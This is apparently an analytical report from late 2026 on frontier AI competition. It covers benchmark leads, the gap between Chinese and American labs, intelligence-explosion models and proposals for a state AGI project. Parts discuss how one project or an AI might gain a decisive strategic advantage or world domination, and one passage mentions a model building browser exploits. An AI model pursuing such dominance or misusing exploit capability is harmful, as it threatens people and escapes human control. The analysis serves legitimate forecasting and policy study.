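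Chinese developers joined the leading group more recently. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, without explaining how to train one. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a laboratory funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model the same day. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But by August 2026 they judged that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue.

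### The frontier in late 2026

Most tests of AI models stop being useful within a year or two, because the best models come to get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute, gets round this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is

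score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch estimates all these quantities together from the benchmark scores alone, without regard to who made a model, when, or with how much compute. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because a test that a model fails or passes completely reveals little about its capability.

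Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats the two as joint leaders of the index.

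Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points take a little over four months (5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years), but OpenAI matched them in eight days.

OpenAI had been training GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic developed its own model, so it did not do four months' work in eight days. A lead in capability is the gap between two models on a given day, while a lead in calendar time is how long the second developer takes to reach the same point. The calendar lead here was only eight days, but that may be misleadingly short because companies choose when to release. OpenAI could have hurried its model out after Anthropic's announcement, or Anthropic could have moved first because it expected OpenAI's. The conversion into months is also rough, because scores rose much faster than 14 points a year during the second half of 2026. At that pace,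 five points would be closer to two months.

A five-point gap is small but not trivial. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, a model at 169 should score 50%. A model at 174 should score 60% if the benchmark's slope is 0.08, or 74% if it is 0.21, the slopes of two real benchmarks in Epoch's data. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

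| Release | Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 122 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 137 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 145 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
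| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | roughly level |

The table gives only some of the models that have led the index. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one laboratory to another, or about once every three or four months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days. Laboratories that fell behind have also regained ground. Anthropic's Fable 5 took the record by one point in June 2026, the company's first time at the top since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years before, according to the news site ProPakistani. Google had a weak summer in 2026 and then gained nine points between early September and mid-October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within three points of one another in October.

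Some of these differences are smaller than the index's revisions. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so a model's score can move when new results come in for other models. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by late October. Lee also found that the leader depended on the subject. Astra led on mathematics, with 170 on a version of the index limited to that subject, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. If AGI requires both, it isn't obvious which company was closer to it.

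Another tester, Artificial Analysis, ranks the models slightly differently. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 on both of its main indices, at 40% to 60% of the cost. Two months later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Prices also suggest close competition, since a company with no serious competitor would have little reason to cut the price of the best model in the world. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a cut to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Eight days later GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same, a fifth less than its predecessor.

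The index is an imperfect measure of who is ahead. Developers can tune models to do well on known benchmarks and may publish only their better results, although Epoch runs tests of its own to limit these distortions. Google DeepMind, one of the competitors, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that set out the index's method, and some of its staff helped write it, though Epoch alone controls the index. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out whatever Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are running privately.

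None of this measures who is closest to AGI. Hong gave the leading models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The investor's conditional claim has therefore not yet been tested. It is usually paired with the idea that the first team will be well ahead of everyone else, which has done badly in about a dozen small tests since GPT-4.

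### How far behind is everyone else?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Estimates of how far they trail closed American models range from about three months to about seven. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached an open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. A Mozilla estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, falls between these two figures.

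The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index limited to that field. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's best models of March and April 2026, while the leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

Benchmark comparisons may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that every benchmark reflects the time when it was written, so a follower can look level on last year's problems while it is still well behind on this year's. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in October, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, which the leading closed models handled best. But the followers also have real abilities beyond their benchmark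 scores. In another Epoch experiment, GLM 5.3 used published security fixes to work out how to attack users who had not yet installed them, and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They cite Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, as an example of the imbalance. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

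Chinese models are closer behind American ones than a rough calculation from compute would suggest. New computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a country with a seventh of another's compute is a little over two years behind in compute. Chinese models are three to seven months behind. Part of the explanation is that several American rivals split the 72%, so none of them has seven times what all of China has. Chinese companies also get chips in ways the figures may miss. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data which suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, who denied in 2025 that chips were being smuggled, has since acknowledged under oath the reports of smuggling.

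The rest of the explanation must be that followers need less compute than leaders. A leader spends much of its compute on experiments that fail, and a follower can skip many of them. A chip shortage may then limit the quality of a country's best model less than it limits how many customers the country can serve and how many new ideas it can try.

On this evidence, the single-team claim seems stronger if "team" means a country. American companies as a group have stayed ahead of Chinese ones for years, but no American company has stayed ahead of the others.

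### Why leads have been short

When one company trains a model that can do something new, its rivals first learn that it can be done. That was also the most valuable information that the bombing of Hiroshima revealed about atomic weapons. OpenAI kept its method for building o1 secret, but by showing that long reasoning worked, it showed other companies which approach to try, and DeepSeek needed about four months to produce its own reasoning model.

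Rivals often know the same methods, too. AI researchers come from a culture of open publication, and companies that wanted to hire the best of them had to let them publish. Some of the most useful papers came from developers who were behind at the time. In 2022 DeepMind published a correction to OpenAI's scaling laws, showing that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. With the same compute budget, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's previous best could beat it if trained on far more text. Every developer got this result at the same time, and it was worth a great deal of money to anyone about to train a large model.

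Research papers leave out the failed experiments and the dozens of small tricks that keep a training run from collapsing, but researchers take that knowledge with them when they change employers. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to help found OpenAI in 2015, Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, though one returned the following year. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so AI companies have to outbid their rivals every year to keep their staff.

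Once the new model is on sale, rivals can also distil it by training their own models on its answers, and on its reasoning if that is visible. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model, to train much smaller models that other companies had released, and these became far better at mathematics. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

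Distillation explains only some of the closeness, though. A model trained to imitate another model's answers seldom overtakes it, so distillation can help a company get close to the lead but usually not take it. OpenAI also could not have built GPT-6.2 Astra from the outputs of a model that Anthropic had released eight days before. Distillation is a plausible reason why Chinese models are months behind rather than years, but the near tie at the top must come from what the leading American companies have in common.

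Frontier developers largely rely on the same hardware suppliers. Nvidia sells to almost every one of them, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its competitors design. When a better chip arrives, all the large buyers get it within months of one another. Google is the main exception, since it has its own line of chips, which another American firm, Broadcom, produces for it. But Google shares these chips with a rival. In October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Google also owns part of Anthropic and so profits from its success, which makes it a little misleading to picture the companies as separate teams in a race.

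The other is money. Investors who missed one company have been eager to fund the next. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, about eight years after OpenAI was founded, and within two years it had models near the frontier and one of the largest data centres in the world. Money does not guarantee success, however. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars, fell well behind in 2025 and had to rebuild its laboratory around expensive new recruits. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis again listed Meta among the few companies offering the best performance for the price, which suggests that a rich company can afford to fail once and try again.

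These reasons weaken the investor's 2014 inference that a remarkable group of people would keep their advantage. Their papers were public, their colleagues could leave, and their success attracted the money that paid for competitors.

### Would someone else have found it anyway?

Sociologists noticed long ago that an inventor is rarely the only person to have an idea. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, oxygen, the telephone and natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs both able people and the right existing parts. Nobody could invent the steamboat before there were steam engines and boats. Once the parts exist, several able people are likely to put them together.

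Robert Merton went further in a 1961 lecture, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He thought it was normal for several scientists to make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had more if the others hadn't read the published paper and stopped. He and a colleague had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

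Separate AI teams have often reached the same result at about the same time. In the weeks around Google's purchase of DeepMind, two researchers in Amsterdam and three at DeepMind independently published almost the same method for training networks that generate images, now called the variational autoencoder. The two Chinese reasoning models released on 20 January 2025 are a weaker example, since both teams had already seen OpenAI's o1.

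It is less clear that multiples show discoveries to be inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance would produce numbers close to Merton's. Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. About 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, close to the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries Merton counted. But 368 will have only one hand on them and another 368 will have none. In this model, many discoveries have a single author and many possible ones are never made, so a long list of multiples is compatible with a good deal of luck.

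The picture also suggests that AI should have more multiples than most fields, because multiples become more common as the number of hands per apple rises. With an average of one hand per apple, 42% of the apples that anyone touches have more than one hand on them. With an average of three, 84% do. AI companies have hired thousands of people to reach for a small number of apples, and they all know roughly where to reach. A single company that kept a breakthrough to itself would be betting that none of the others was about to find it.

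This older research is weaker evidence about timing. Historians count calculus as a simultaneous discovery, though Newton worked it out about ten years before Leibniz, a gap long enough to win a war. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years, and physicists in five countries had seen the same possibility in 1939. So research on simultaneous discoveries supports the view that a second team would build AGI, but gives little reason to expect it within months of the first. The evidence for a gap of months comes from the recent record of AI, and depends on conditions that could change.

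### What could make leads longer

Publishing has already declined. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition as one reason. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers by six months. The quick reproduction of o1 suggests that secrecy alone gives a team little advantage, but that was a single case, and the idea behind o1 was fairly easy to guess once people had seen the model at work. A technique that left no trace in a model's answers might stay secret for longer, at least until someone who knew it moved to another lab.

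Training costs may reduce the number of competitors. If one model costs $100 billion to train, as Chessen and Martell thought possible by 2027, very few companies can try, and investors who doubt that second place is profitable may stop funding it. But although staying at the front gets more expensive every year, matching last year's best models gets cheaper. Stewart summarises Epoch research which finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology. These trends should leave fewer companies at the front without making those just behind fall further back.

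Tighter chip rules would mostly affect the gap between countries. According to Linford, American lawmakers were trying in December 2026 to add new curbs to the annual defence bill. Effective rules could put China further behind, since Chinese developers have so far relied partly on chips they were not supposed to have. Epoch also finds that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in semiconductor supply. But controls would not help either OpenAI or Anthropic pull ahead of the other, and they give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to make their own chips.

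A growing gap between the models that companies sell and the ones they keep would be the hardest change to see from outside. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so for most of that time its real lead was larger than anyone outside could know. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008, by the third day of its run. Nobody outside can tell from the index whether that model was the one Anthropic put on sale a few days later or something better.

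Keeping a model inside the company also closes off several ways for rivals to catch up. They cannot query the model to distil it, and they may not know it exists. Until now, companies have had a strong reason to release each model, because they need revenue to pay for the next. That reason weakens if a model becomes more valuable for doing research than as a product. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next frontier model until January and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve their successors. A company would probably not propose this unless it expected such models to be useful in its own research, where a lead of a few months might be worth more than it has ever been in the market.

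## Could a small lead become a decisive one?

In most industries, a three-month lead gives a company a small, brief advantage. It could matter much more in AI if AI systems take over the research, because the leader might make years of ordinary progress before the next team reached the same point. Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked when one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chose to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition, which requires a large enough advantage to achieve "complete world domination".

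### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will be in takeoff at the same time, and the ones behind will have plenty of time to buy, copy or steal what the leader knows. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. Bostrom imagines a leader six months ahead whose system takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to become a superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

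To judge how long leads usually are, Bostrom tabulated the years in which countries first had each of six strategic technologies. The Soviet Union followed the United States by four years with the fission bomb, one year with the fusion bomb, about one year with the intercontinental missile, and five years with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The United States followed the Soviet Union by a few months in launching a satellite and a few weeks in putting a person in space. The lags ranged from a few weeks to five years, even though both governments hid much of their work. With any of these leads, a project could complete a takeoff lasting a few days before its rival caught up, but not one lasting twenty years.

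The table offers little basis for a more precise conclusion. All six contests were between the same two countries, so they are closer to one case than to six. The gaps also depend on what counts as having the technology. The fusion gap, for example, triples if the Soviet device of 1953 is excluded. More importantly, none of these technologies did much to speed up its own development, and AI is expected to be different because it could. None of the leaders went on to dominate the world, even though the United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons.

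Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, disagreed about whether the United States could have used its early nuclear lead to dominate the world. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third recalled Bostrom's point that human leaders avoid large gambles. A government might refuse an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI with a different attitude to risk might accept it.

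Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the same discussion that a small project could outgrow everyone else. If a team with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's output at the time. Christiano also thought other people were more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than to let it take theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. His arithmetic is less reassuring now, because a company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold increase in productivity to reach the same $10 trillion.

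### How AI could speed up its own progress

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without needing more chips. It would start when a developer trained a model that could do everything its researchers do. The developer would run as many copies as its chips allowed and set them to work on better algorithms. Each improvement would let the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones, which would then look for the next improvement. The process could move much faster than ordinary economic growth because it wouldn't have to wait for new factories or deliveries.

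The difficulty is that good ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from the record of past research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this. It depends on a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

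2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, would then take 30 months if r is 1, ten months if r is 2, and more than 13 years if r is 0.7.

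In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at about 1.2 when AI first automates research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The ten doublings take about 19 months if r is 1.2, more than 4,000 years if it is 0.4, and under eight months if it is 3.6, so the estimate leaves open whether there would be an explosion at all. The evidence for r is weak because researchers, compute and data have all grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much past progress came from research effort alone.

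Davidson and Houlden also estimate that full automation would at first make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range of two to 32 times. Combining these guesses with others about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, they put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that more than ten years would at about 20%. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that its range for the limits was probably too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

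AI could also design better chips and eventually run the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think these slower loops could bring very fast growth even if the software loop stalls. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only the chips a developer already has. An explosion that depended on the whole supply chain would spread power among many countries and industries.

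### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose a team is three months ahead of its only rival when it automates its research and starts to progress five times as fast. The rival continues at the ordinary pace and automates its own research three months later. The leader is still three months ahead by the calendar, but in those months it has made as much progress as would ordinarily take 15. Its lead would be six months of ordinary progress if automation had only doubled its speed, and 30 months if automation had made it ten times as fast.

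The jump in speed need not be sudden. As long as the rival follows the same path three months behind, the gap between them is the leader's progress over the last three months, so it shrinks again if the leader slows down. If r is below 1, or if software nears the limit of what the available chips can do, progress slows and the rival nearly catches up within three months. A leader who wants lasting power therefore has to use the advantage while it exists.

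Leaks shrink the gap too. Suppose that a fifth of the leader's advances reach the rival at once and add to the rival's own work. At five times the ordinary speed, the leader makes five months of progress each month and leaks one of them. The rival now moves at twice its old speed, so it automates its research after six weeks instead of three months. By then the leader has made only seven and a half months of progress. In general, if L is the lead in months, s is the leader's speed and f is the fraction that leaks, the gap when the rival automates is

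L × s / (1 + s × f).

| Leader's speed | No leaks | A fifth leaks | Half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times ordinary | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3 months |
| 5 times ordinary | 15 months | 7.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 times ordinary | 30 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 20 times ordinary | 60 months | 12 months | 5.5 months |

*The leader's advantage, in months of ordinary progress, when a rival three months behind automates its research.*

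If a fifth of a leader's methods leak, a three-month head start never grows beyond 15 months of ordinary progress, however fast the leader moves. Secrecy therefore matters more than speed once the leader is moving quickly. But the formula overstates how much the rival gains, because it assumes that leaks are instant and that the rival can use everything it learns. Ord guessed that the key ideas from a well-guarded project would take between two months and two years to get out, and most of that range would be too late to help a rival three months behind.

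The head start may also be much shorter than three months. In November 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within eight days. A team moving at five times the ordinary speed would make 40 days of ordinary progress in that time, which seems unlikely to let it dominate.

### How much research does AI already do?

Research takes both the skill to carry out experiments and the judgement to choose them. Researchers call this judgement taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure taste separately. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the answers. The tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no experiment code. A second AI system, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours of computing time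 on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions, with the same AI system to run their experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, against $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

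This is good evidence that models have become efficient experimenters, but efficiency is only part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The models did not choose which problems to work on, and the tasks gave them quick, reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

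None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new idea. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But none of the human experts' submissions contained a new idea either, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

The developers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. It said it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the priorities, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed successfully. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*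 similarly reports that the company is handing a growing share of development to AI, but that no system can yet design its own successor.

More code and more agent hours don't mean research is going faster by the same factor. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part instant, the researcher can do at most twice as much work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made a similar point about Anthropic's rising code output.

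METR got closer to measuring the overall effect when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or three times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. The estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, which would have made its earlier progress look different from theirs.

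In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. Anthropic considers acceleration "dramatic" once AI doubles the pace of progress. The company said in documents for its share offering that it might reach this threshold imminently, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

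Twofold acceleration would turn a three-month lead into six months of ordinary progress, which is far from decisive. Whether the acceleration continues matters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes it knows useful things its competitors don't.

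### What could keep the lead small

Even a million copies of a brilliant researcher would have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Eth and Davidson consider two versions of this problem and think there may be ways around both. Researchers often need large experiments to test an algorithm, but they might be able to learn more from smaller ones. Training a new model from scratch takes months, so a leader three months ahead might finish only one big training run before its rival caught up, but it might be able to improve an existing model instead.

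*TasteVal* gives this reply some support, since halving the computing time a researcher needs is as good as doubling the speed of the chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better taste alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that what they measured on one chip also holds for experiments on thousands of chips.

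They also put their result into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. With full automation, progress sustained itself under most of the plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating nearly all of the research may therefore be much less powerful than automating all of it.

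Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level can keep out the best-resourced governments. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. In the example above, a government that stole the leader's weights at the end of the third month would make up 15 months of progress in a day, provided it had the chips and the skill to use them. Staff who leave can also take ideas with them. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that aims to automate machine-learning research.

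A leader can gain an advantage by learning from everyone else while keeping its own work secret. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo responds to the objection that no project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He argues that a leader doesn't have to, if it can use the rest of the world's innovations and add its own.

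### From better AI to power over others

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of 15 months of ordinary progress, or even five years, would be enough. AI may improve in small steps, none of which is decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might overpower a country at level 15, but not one at level 29. People who expect the first AGI to dominate seem to imagine instead some level of capability at which AI can defeat anyone whose AI is even one level lower. The small-steps argument doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, but it means that anyone who predicts one has to say how large the gap must be.

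Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which have to be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies are slow to turn such technologies into dominance. Robotics has improved more slowly than software, so a superintelligence might design an excellent drone within an hour, but manufacturing it might take a year. Software weapons are the main exception, because a system that could break into an enemy's networks would need no factory. The attack could still fail if the enemy noticed and disconnected those networks.

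The opposing case depends on science moving so fast that existing weapons become obsolete. An OpenAI paper on international security considers what would happen if a century of military science took place every decade. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose deterrent value depends on being hard to find. At that pace, before the last submarine began its first patrol, military science would already be fifty years past where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. An enemy might be able to find the submarine by then.

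Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated a large army in a ground war of a hundred hours. To fit 20 years of ordinary progress into a three-month lead, the leader would have to move 80 times as fast as usual. That is well above Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, though an accelerating intelligence explosion could reach that speed later. The leader would also have to produce weapons, not just better AI.

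Unlike Iraq, the countries most likely to be second in AI have nuclear weapons. To dominate such a country, the leader would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly every warhead. It would also have to be confident of success before it tried, without being able to rehearse against the real target. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 200 warheads, ten would be left, enough to destroy ten cities. The rival would probably act before such an attack, perhaps by trying to sabotage the leader's data centres.

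## Has any government started a Manhattan Project of AI, and how large could one be?

By early December 2026 no government had announced a project that pools its country's leading AI researchers and compute to build AGI. The United States has come closest, at least in words. An official commission asked Congress for such a project in 2024, and a year later the president compared a new science programme to the original Manhattan Project. That programme exists, but its purpose is not to build AGI.

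### Proposals for a state project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state project. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on an analogy with Covid. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI models to keep improving until a frightening demonstration, such as a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, convinces the doubters. The government would then act late and clumsily but on an enormous scale, moving a few hundred researchers to a secure site and building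 a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

His main reason is spying. He thinks no private company could protect its model weights from a foreign government that made stealing them its top priority, and that this alone might justify a state project. He also wants a technology with this much military power under the chain of command that controls nuclear weapons, rather than under a chief executive or a nonprofit board. If a safety test gave a worrying result, competing companies would find it hard to slow down together, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to investigate. He also thinks only a government could persuade or force other countries to give up their own superintelligence projects.

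He expects the project to be a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, who would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the inverted commas are his). It would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than it would Los Alamos, despite its name. Congress would fund it, and the Senate might confirm the senior officials, because he doesn't want to repeat the wartime secrecy that kept even the vice-president from knowing about the bomb.

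*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the growth of AI and its military importance but disputes his forecast. His own comparison with defence contractors counts against the forecast, because the Pentagon buys the fighter aircraft it needs from Boeing and Lockheed Martin without merging the two. Aschenbrenner could reply that nobody can steal a fighter by copying a file, as they could with a model's weights. His case for a merger would then depend heavily on whether separate companies could secure their weights with the government's help.

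In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study relations between the two countries, used the first recommendation of its annual report to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund the project and let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts the government's orders ahead of everyone else's.

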